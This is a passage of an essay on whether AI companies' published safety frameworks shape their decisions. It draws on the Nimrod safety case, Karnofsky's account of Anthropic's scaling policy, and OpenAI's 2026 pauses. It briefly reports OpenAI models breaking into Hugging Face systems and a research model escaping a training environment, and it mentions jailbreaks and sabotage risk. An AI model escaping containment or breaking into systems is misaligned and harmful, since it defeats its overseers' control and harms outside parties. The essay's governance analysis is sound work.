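A *safety case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulations introduced in 2002 required one for British military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane that had entered service in 1969. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. They finished in 2005. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when fuel overflowed and met a hot pipe.

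The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted 80. Its central finding was that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

The people who worked on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts that they collected old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe when they should have been looking for ways in which it was not. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was among them. The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the fire risk "tolerable". According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ approved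 the work without reading any of the reports.

The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance*, a review in the London Review of Books. An organisation can spend a lot on a document that does nothing for safety, so the effort put into a long system card is weak evidence that anyone used it to make a decision.

Haddon-Cave blamed the organisations as well as individuals. The ministry had been through years of cuts and reorganisation, with a target of reducing costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the review that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets. That expectation was part of the plan the ministry followed in practice. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave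 also criticised safety cases for their length and obscure language, for audits that checked only the process and for the lack of input from the equipment's operators. He repeated a recommendation that military safety cases become shorter, home-grown "risk cases". The new name would at least stop authors from starting with the conclusion that the equipment is safe.

The Nimrod case is only partly an example of decoupling in good faith. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. But the ministry's team and QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. They could miss it without deceiving anyone, just by trusting that somebody else had done the work.

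### Conditions that favour decoupling

Neither group of planners had lived through the disaster it was planning for. They took thousands of safe voyages and decades of safe flights as evidence that their arrangements worked. AI companies are in a similar position with the worst harms in their frameworks, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help. Experience with smaller problems is of limited help. Skinner and Reilly judged the national oil-spill plan of 1989 adequate for almost all spills, but nobody could cope with the exceptional one.

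Companies test models at each major release, so they get much more practice at testing than at halting a release. Most of the frameworks that METR compared include conditions for halting one, but a company may go years without meeting them.

Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. Telling whether a school has educated someone, for example, is harder than inspecting a car. They counted research and development units among the organisations whose output is hard to judge. An AI company's output is easy to judge in some ways and hard in others. Customers soon notice if a model writes bad code, but they have no good way to find out whether it would help a terrorist. The theory suggests that the company would manage the model's abilities closely and its safety much more loosely.

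Outside assessors could change this, but QinetiQ was an outside assessor too, so much depends on whether assessors look at the work itself or only at a description of it. METR has at least looked at the AI agents used inside four companies and published its own findings. Assessors could learn more from a timed exercise in which a company acts as though a model had just failed a test. They would see who has the authority to stop the launch and how long it takes.

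It is harder to tell whether the people who write AI companies' documents are separate from the people who do the work. The ministry hired a contractor to write much of its safety case, whereas OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer work inside the companies whose models they review. Compliance frameworks are probably at greater risk of diverging from practice, because the people who write them have to satisfy a statute and may be lawyers who never run a test. Documents written inside a company can also diverge from what it does. For more than a year, OpenAI's published framework contained "low" and "medium" levels that the company did not use, and OpenAI then changed the document to match its practice.

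Companies with similar frameworks may not act similarly. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to adopt much the same formal structure while doing quite different things in practice. AI companies' frameworks resemble one another, and many of the companies promised theirs together in Seoul. They may have been copying what outsiders wanted to see, but the resemblance could equally have arisen because they faced the same dangers and read the same research.

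### The trouble with learning from disasters

Investigators rarely study a plan closely until it has failed. A terminal with an equally bad plan but no accident gets no presidential report, and neither does a crew that contains a spill within an hour. The Exxon Valdez and Nimrod cases are therefore good evidence of how plans differ from practice, but not of how often they do. Clarke's idea has a similar weakness. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke and reported that the book uses "fantasy documents" to describe most corporate contingency plans. If most plans deserve the label, it does little to identify which companies are heading for trouble.

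Research on safety cases has not shown whether the Nimrod's was typical. Sujan et al. (2016) noted the criticism that safety cases encourage box-ticking, and a lack of evidence that they help regulators. Studies of compulsory disclosure in other industries are more useful because they include companies that never had a disaster.

The reports that follow a disaster may also be fantasy documents. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argued that official "lessons learned" are often written to prove that officials have acted. Skinner and Reilly ran two of the federal bodies responsible for preparing for oil spills, so readers have some reason to be wary of their recommendations, but less reason to doubt their record of when the barge left or how much dispersant was at the terminal.

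The comparison with AI is weakest on technical knowledge. Alyeska knew how to load a barge, and Larkfield knows how to repeat a test, so inspections and surprise drills could make either of them keep its promises. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of an AI system much more capable than the people who supervise it. A company that promises such control is making the same kind of claim Alyeska made when it estimated that it would recover half of the oil, and drills would not make the claim true. The company would be more honest if it wrote down which parts of its plan nobody knows how to carry out.

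## The argument that publishing improves decisions inside the company

Defenders of published safety plans accept that companies write them partly for outsiders, and think this is why the plans work. A company looks bad if it breaks a public commitment, so its managers put people and money into work they would otherwise have postponed. Suppose a tester at Larkfield asks for two more days and the head of sales refuses. If Larkfield has published a rule requiring tests of the final model, the tester can reply that skipping the test would make the company's public statement false.

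### Embarrassment as a forcing function

The argument rests largely on the account of Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the first safety frameworks. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the work on the version released in February 2026. That month he described in detail what he thought the earlier versions had achieved and where they had gone wrong.

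The original idea was that once a company had publicly made its next model depend on certain protections, its staff would hurry to finish them, because otherwise the company would have to delay the model or miss a standard it had itself linked to safety. Karnofsky expected companies to work hard to avoid that embarrassment, so the promise did not have to be unbreakable. He did not expect them to stop development for long on their own. METR's proposal even let a company continue in some cases if its rivals would not slow down, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

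When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy, it described its original hopes in similar terms. It had wanted "an internal forcing function" that would make a large and growing staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. If a framework works this way, critics such as Collman and colleagues, who focus on weak promises to stop, may be overlooking much of its effect, because the pressure begins long before any model reaches the point at which the company would have to stop.

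### The ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's earlier policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. The ASL-3 rules for released models mainly concern people with fairly modest resources and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low.

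Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The classifiers have to withstand "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. Karnofsky believes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like it.

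The researchers could not do this alone. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep the classifiers fast and cheap to run without weakening them, and adjust the systems as the classifiers changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decide which customers deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers under the same rules. Many of these people were busy with other work, reported to different managers and had their own opinions about what was dangerous.

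If one group neglects its share, the work of the others may be wasted. An attacker who finds a partner platform without the classifiers doesn't need to defeat them. As a hypothetical example, if six groups each had an 80% chance of doing their part, independently of one another, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time. If each group's chance rose to 95%, all six would succeed about 74% of the time. A modest change in each group's priorities could therefore greatly improve the result.

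Karnofsky thinks the policy changed those priorities by creating *common knowledge*: everyone knew the goal and knew that everyone else knew it. An engineer might see little point in spending a week on a classifier that the sales team could quietly switch off for large customers. The work seems more worthwhile if the engineer knows that the sales team also has to answer for the goal. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer took part in decisions across the company that might affect the safeguards, and met regularly with people from many departments. Staff whose action or delay endangered the goal could expect objections, and someone might take the matter to senior managers.

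A company could do much of this in private. Its chief executive could set the same goal in a memo to everyone, appoint the same officer and hold the same meetings. Publishing the goal adds the chance that outsiders will notice a failure, which makes it harder for managers to drop the goal in a busy month. But Zhu found that companies often revise their frameworks without telling readers what has changed, which makes outsiders less likely to notice. Anthropic's goal was public and had the leadership's support, so Karnofsky's account cannot show how much publicity and support each contributed.

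### What the writers of the safeguards report learned

When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed it had met its own standard. Karnofsky, who worked on the resulting safeguards report, found writing it useful in itself. Gathering information from many sources into one place helped the writers see where the protections were weakest and which claims the rest of the argument depended on. Anthropic agreed that the report had improved its understanding of the risks, and later used it as the starting point for its regular risk reports.

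The Nimrod safety case was written to confirm that the aircraft was safe, and gathering documents for it did not help find the aircraft's weaknesses. Anthropic's writers could have made the same mistake, since they too were explaining why their employer had met a standard. Karnofsky says they learned about weaknesses instead, but he gives no example of a weakness that the writing exposed and the company then fixed.

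The report continued to affect decisions after it came out. Staff regularly consider exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers work, and Karnofsky has often heard colleagues object that "we'll have to explain why in our next update". This objection mainly discourages changes that nobody would want to defend in print, since a manager with a good reason can still make the change and explain it.

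The argument holds only if staff expect another report. A company that publishes a single report has a reason to prepare well for it, but much less reason to maintain its safeguards afterwards. Because Anthropic publishes risk reports regularly, staff who weaken a safeguard can expect to have to explain it soon. Reporting only to the board might produce some of the same caution. But directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise, while outside researchers can compare each public report with the previous one and with other companies' reports.

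### Effort in the wrong place

Karnofsky is less confident about the policy's effect on security. ASL-3 also required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's classifiers. The policy led to a concerted effort and helped Anthropic build up its security work faster. Much of the effort went into limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which would make the weights slow to steal because the files are so large. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable but debatable bet. He worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

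Staff also disagreed about what the "ASL-3 security" standard meant. Some thought Anthropic was trying to protect the weights even from technically skilled employees with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not require protection against such employees, and the company would probably have met that easier standard without the new limits on data.

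A forcing function can make a company work hard on a problem without ensuring that it is the right one. He has doubts even about the classifiers, his best example of success. He is unsure whether the protection was worth the energy that went into it, and whether moderate resistance to jailbreaks on many subjects would have been better than strong resistance on a few. It is also unclear how large the danger was. Anthropic reported that because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but that the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, which had ambiguous results.

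Karnofsky concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. People generally understood Anthropic's higher safety levels to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without drastically slowing the company's work. Staff prepared for those levels less urgently than they had for ASL-3. He compared this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record. The higher levels also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, which contributed to the 2026 rewrite.

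Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer threatens to delay models until the safeguards are ready. It relies instead on the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and people at the company have debated whether those will push it as hard. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic. He doesn't think the old policy ever made staff put safeguards above everything else, and staff who miss a goal still face annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Some of the goals seem better suited to putting pressure on the company than others. For example, Anthropic wants to develop a way of attacking its own systems that achieves more than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and it would be fairly easy to tell if it failed. Another goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and Anthropic could meet it by starting a few, even if they never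 produced anything.

### Aspirational talk

In a 2013 article, the Danish scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued more generally that a difference between a company's words and its actions can lead to improvement. Most writers on corporate social responsibility treat such a difference as a fault to remove. Christensen and colleagues called promises that go beyond current practice *aspirational talk*. Managers who describe their company as better than it is give employees and critics a standard to hold them to, and may come to believe in it themselves. If companies could describe only what they had already achieved, they might set themselves easier aims.

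OpenAI's recent statements on safety cases are a possible example. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. The public statement came before the change in practice, as we would expect if publishing improves decisions. But OpenAI was already working on rules for safety cases when it made the September statement, so it may have been announcing a decision it would have carried out anyway.

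Aspirational statements can also take the place of action. If Larkfield says that it "aspires to" six weeks of testing for every model, the announcement might impress investors and lawmakers, and the company might gain little more by doing the tests. Without a date, it can put them off for years. For the statement to influence decisions, testers have to be able to quote it in meetings without damaging their careers, and someone outside the company has to remember it. If employees decide that their managers never meant it, they will probably take the next promise less seriously.

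Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic suggests another limit. Christensen and colleagues accepted talk well ahead of practice, but Anthropic's more distant goals seemed daunting and abstract to staff. A company might therefore do better to publish its long-term aims separately from the work it expects to finish this year. Anthropic's new policy does something like this by separating its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans.

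### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted or delayed work several times in 2026, and linked only some of these decisions to its published framework. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's Critical level, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in which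 other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not mention the framework in the remarks quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

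The decision of 7 August is the best evidence here for the argument that publishing improves decisions. OpenAI had published its framework well before any model came near the Critical level, and when one did, the company slowed its work. OpenAI reported that the stricter rules brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

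The rest is harder to credit to the framework. OpenAI stopped some research immediately after the Hugging Face incident, before it reached its conclusion about Astra, and a company with no framework might well have done the same after its models broke into another company. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), though it said the incident had shown how urgent they were. OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left without a pause. The bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet may also have been stricter than anything in the published framework, in which case OpenAI did more for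 safety than its public plan required.

### How much the evidence can support

Karnofsky helped invent the frameworks and led the rewriting of Anthropic's, so he is not neutral. The new policy keeps most of what he describes as successes, such as public goals and published reports, and drops most of what he describes as failures, so his history of the old policy is also an argument for the new one. He does volunteer doubts about the work he is proudest of, which makes him more believable. But Anthropic's agreement with him adds little, because the company was explaining the same rewrite. A product manager who had spent a year answering complaints about the classifiers might describe the policy's effects quite differently.

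It is also impossible to know whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers without the policy. OpenAI strengthened its own protections in June 2025 as its models approached a biological threshold in its framework, and Anthropic reported that some other companies had installed similar classifiers. The published frameworks may have led to these measures, but the companies may also have been responding to the same danger.

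The actions of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 allow a rough comparison. Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause in February, while OpenAI still had one. On 14 August Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause, as Axios reported. This fits the idea that published commitments affect decisions. But the companies had different models and different security failures, so the commitment may not explain why they acted differently.

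An assessor with access to a company's internal plans could run a better test by checking whether the company met its public goals more often than private goals of similar difficulty. Companies probably prefer to publish goals they expect to meet, so the assessor would need to know how likely staff thought they were to meet each goal when they set it.

Karnofsky himself thinks frameworks work mostly through employees who take them seriously. If a company adopted its framework only to look good, he expects it to have little or no effect and the company to abandon it once it becomes costly. Here he concedes a good deal to the critics. He hopes that companies with committed staff will do good work and that the others will feel pressure to match the parts outsiders can see. Meyer and Rowan's theory also predicts that companies will copy the visible parts, but without doing the work behind them.

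Outside pressure might lead a reluctant company to hire people who care about safety, but the company also has to keep them and give them authority. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Axios reported that the company's head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams had both left by mid-August. OpenAI nevertheless paused its training that summer, so at least some people with the power to stop it were still willing to do so.

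## The argument that one document cannot be both a public promise and a working plan

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with the company's success against jailbreaks, but he came to think it was meant to do too many things at once. Outsiders value a promise because it is hard to change, and they can rely on it only if the company will keep it even when that becomes a burden. A working plan should change whenever the people following it learn something new. A company that puts both in one text, however sincerely, may have to choose between following a plan it no longer believes in and changing a promise that other people have relied on. The clearest dispute about this problem concerns version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the company's commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short.

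### Three jobs in one policy

Anthropic was open about the old policy having several purposes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, describes the policy as both "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards and "an internal operating procedure". Anthropic also hoped that other companies would use the policy as a prototype and that regulators might learn from it.

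Karnofsky identified three purposes the policy served. It recommended what all developers would have to do to make AI safe, it gave Anthropic a framework for assessing risk in public, and it was the company's own plan for finishing its safeguards. Each purpose calls for a different kind of writing. A recommendation to the whole industry should be based on how large the danger is, even if no single company could realistically follow it alone. A risk assessment should be accurate, whatever the consequences, and a company plan should be something staff can carry out.

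The same change to a policy can look very different to someone who reads the policy as a plan and someone who reads it as a promise. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. A manager would probably call that sensible, but someone who had taken the deadline as a promise would see a company miss a deadline and then give itself twice as long.

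In May 2025, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only those working for a state. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that people seeking weapons were more likely to bypass the safeguards on the public version than to get a stolen copy. That reasoning may well have been right, but when a company narrows a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did so because of its reasoning or because of the deadline.

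### Pressure to find a capability absent

Under the old policy, the most demanding requirements applied at two thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached. One covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons, including chemical and biological ones. The other, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Karnofsky thought the company could not meet the security requirements for these levels in time without a pause or something equally disruptive, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years.

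A technical finding about one model could therefore have stopped much of the company's work. Karnofsky reported enormous pressure, which he had felt himself, to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. He also thought a pause would achieve little, because the evidence of danger would probably still be ambiguous. The company would seem to be giving a false alarm, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and recruit.

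This kind of pressure can work without anyone lying. Suppose Larkfield has promised to stop development for a year if a model can do a junior engineer's job, but its framework doesn't specify how many of the 20 test tasks the model must complete. Its latest model completes 12. If the result were only going into a report, the testers could just record the score. Because it might stop development, somebody asks whether four of the tasks were too easy and whether a real junior engineer would also have to deal with customers. Both are fair questions, but nobody would have pressed them as hard if the model had completed only six tasks.

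Anthropic's own statements show how much room there was for judgement. On 10 February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold, AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The policy rewrite two weeks later removed that threshold.

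Crossing AI R&D-4 would not in itself have forced a pause, so the timing is weaker evidence than it looks that Anthropic abolished the rule just before breaking it. Crossing it would have required the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had already adopted, and a written case explaining how the company had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the day it announced its finding.

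Karnofsky gives no example of the pressure changing a finding, and he was arguing for the policy that removed that pressure. But his account is also against his employer's interest, because it gives outsiders a reason to doubt every earlier announcement that a model had fallen short of a threshold.

### How version 3.0 separates the jobs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a table that lists the company's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. One row covers models that could help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model present a strong argument that the model will not make an attack significantly more likely. Doing so would probably require security against state-level thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections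 to more uses of the model and advise policymakers on the most likely threats.

The difference between what Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do itself is larger for models that could automate AI research. It recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not get around. It plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced. Readers can now see how far the company's plans fall short of what it thinks safety requires.

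Public assessment now happens in the risk reports. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard. In a risk report, it only has to describe the risk, however high, and explain why it is going ahead. Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to be honest when their conclusions no longer have such drastic consequences.

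The Frontier Safety Roadmap now serves as Anthropic's plan. For each goal, the company asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was feasible. Anthropic retained some promises to delay. It would hold back a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and could not yet make a strong case for safety, or if every competitor with such a model could make that case and Anthropic could not match them. Karnofsky expects these promises to do little good or harm, partly because companies know little about their rivals' safeguards.

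Anthropic could have published the Roadmap and kept the old policy. Karnofsky thought staff would then have two incompatible plans, one to build whatever would make the risk very low and the other to do the most useful work they could finish. To avoid confusion, managers would have had to announce clearly that the Roadmap should guide daily work. The old policy would then have stayed on the website even though the company had told its staff not to follow it.

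Some of that gap may already have existed. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it became public. That May, Anthropic still described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". But when it announced the new version, Anthropic said it had recognised from the start that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. The two statements are compatible if the May statement referred only to the safeguards Anthropic had defined, since it had left the higher levels largely blank, but the company did not say so. Karnofsky was also only one adviser, and others at Anthropic may have been more hopeful.

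The new arrangement doesn't completely separate promises from plans. The Roadmap is a working plan, and Anthropic publishes it partly to push itself to carry it out. Karnofsky's objection is therefore limited to cases where a company adopts as its own plan a standard that the whole industry ought to meet but that the company is unwilling to meet first. He accepts publishing a working plan that the company can carry out alone.

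### What outsiders thought Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts online discussion of AI risk. He had pressed Anthropic employees about what he saw as an earlier promise not to push forward the state of AI capabilities. Many of them denied that the company had broken it. He recalled them telling him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was different. They said it bound Anthropic to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and that Habryka should hold the company to it. At most, they told him that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, not that the promise depended on other companies making the same one.

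Habryka argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He thought a pause would really depend on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea when the time came, a condition the policy did not mention. In his view, the honest course would have been for Anthropic to tell anyone who took the policy as binding that it was an internal document, released for transparency, and that it committed the company to nothing.

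Other critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise that people had relied on, in some cases when choosing a career. One accepted that everybody had expected revisions, but thought people had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the commitment to pause. Anthropic does benefit from this kind of trust when it recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that many people had joined the company because it was known for some responsible practice, though he did not name the policy as an example.

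Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism, writing that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself and that Anthropic was responsible for that. But he had always expected a completely new kind of framework to change drastically, as other projects of his had. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, though he was surprised at how few people said who had promised what. He could not recall hearing such a promise himself, and had mostly seen critics repeat one remark by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger.

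Hubinger replied that the critics had misread his remark. He had been responding to a claim that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause. He had said that the text stated the conditions, but had not claimed that Anthropic would never change the policy. He added that his case for such policies had always depended on their becoming law. He now thought this extremely unlikely, so he agreed that people should expect less from them, and he saw the new version as an attempt to reduce risk through transparency instead.

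Hubinger's defence works only for the literal meaning of the remark, because a person who hears that the conditions for a pause are in the text will normally assume that the company means to keep them there until they apply. Habryka's evidence is his memory of private conversations with people he did not name, so nobody can check the wording. His account is more credible because Karnofsky, who had reason to defend the company, agreed that it had created a similar impression.

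### The escape clause

Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old promise was never unconditional. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund traced the "escape clause" that Anthropic had put in a footnote. Under the first version, from 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and AI itself could help prevent it.

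The second version, from October 2024, broadened the clause considerably. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The answer to the critics therefore depends partly on when they relied on the promise. Ordinary competition would not have released Anthropic from its first policy, so someone who took a job there in early 2024 because of the commitment to pause had not misread the policy. A year later, a careful reader could have found that the commitment depended on what rivals did. But many readers probably read only the executive summary, where Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment and did not mention the exception.

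Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to use the clause to avoid a pause. Karnofsky had considered waiting until it did, but he expected that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could scrap commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He thought an early, principled revision would send a better message. Williams and Freund worried that companies might still use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, since many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

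### Why two researchers changed their minds

Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but were giving their own views. Their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". In their view, the commitment to pause had made it more embarrassing for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They did not expect a risk report that called the danger unacceptable and then defended the release to draw the same reaction.

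Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund became more positive after considering Anthropic's alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the commitment and relied on the escape clause, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly and add other measures.

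Williams and Freund valued the risk reports because no other leading AI company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. The Roadmap gave outsiders near-term goals to check, while the old policy had offered broad standards that Anthropic had never defined. Anthropic had also kept all its existing safeguards. But Williams and Freund pointed out that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They also thought it had let people believe the pause was binding and had "failed to correct that impression".

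Their comparison is a good argument for what Anthropic did in February 2026 if the company was never likely to pause. They thought a pause was unlikely, which is partly why they were less worried than other critics. But if a pause was unlikely, the earlier years look worse. If people at Anthropic also doubted that the company would pause, the commitment had become a poor guide to what it would do, while still attracting staff and reassuring lawmakers.

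The new division also has a drawback. Anthropic now recommends safeguards to the industry that it will not adopt alone, which one critic compared to preaching veganism while eating meat. Karnofsky replied that lawmakers would correctly learn that companies will not adopt such safeguards unless somebody makes them. Williams and Freund agreed that collective action was needed, but thought that by its own logic Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

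### The policy since February 2026

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. In April, after readers found some of the wording unclear, Anthropic explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still in force in early December, added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the policy did not require it. This may accurately describe how Anthropic's leaders think, but it gives outsiders very little to rely on.

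The July revision also introduced the lightly redacted risk reports that most staff now receive. In February Anthropic had promised the full text to everyone with regular clearance, but as the company grew, it decided that some information important to the assessment might be too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic had separated the assessment from the plan, but it still could not give everyone the same version of the assessment, even inside the company.

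The Roadmap has had some early successes. By April Anthropic had met the rather easy goal of launching its "moonshot" security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed its goal of at least matching its bug bounty, almost three months early, having started with only "moderate confidence" of success. This is the effect Karnofsky hoped achievable goals would have. However, Anthropic itself chose the goal and made the comparison, and finishing so early may mean the target was too low.

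Events in November were a better test of what he had written about pressure. By then, Anthropic had redefined its threshold for automated research twice since February. The July definition lets the company declare the threshold met if it observes, or merely expects, AI progress at double the normal rate, provided that automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus. It based the decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

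The threshold closely resembles AI R&D-5, one of the two that Karnofsky had worried about. Once Anthropic no longer faced the threat of a forced pause, it declared the threshold met before any single model had clearly reached it, much as he would have predicted. But it announced this to investors, and companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose risks, so those reasons may explain the declaration instead. The declaration may also have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

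On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wanted development to slow down, and he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules he wanted made law. The company had given up its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Karnofsky could fairly cite the pause as evidence that a company with a more flexible policy can still act. Habryka could reply that nobody reading the policy in October would have known whether to expect a pause.

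## What former employees say about internal and public accounts of safety

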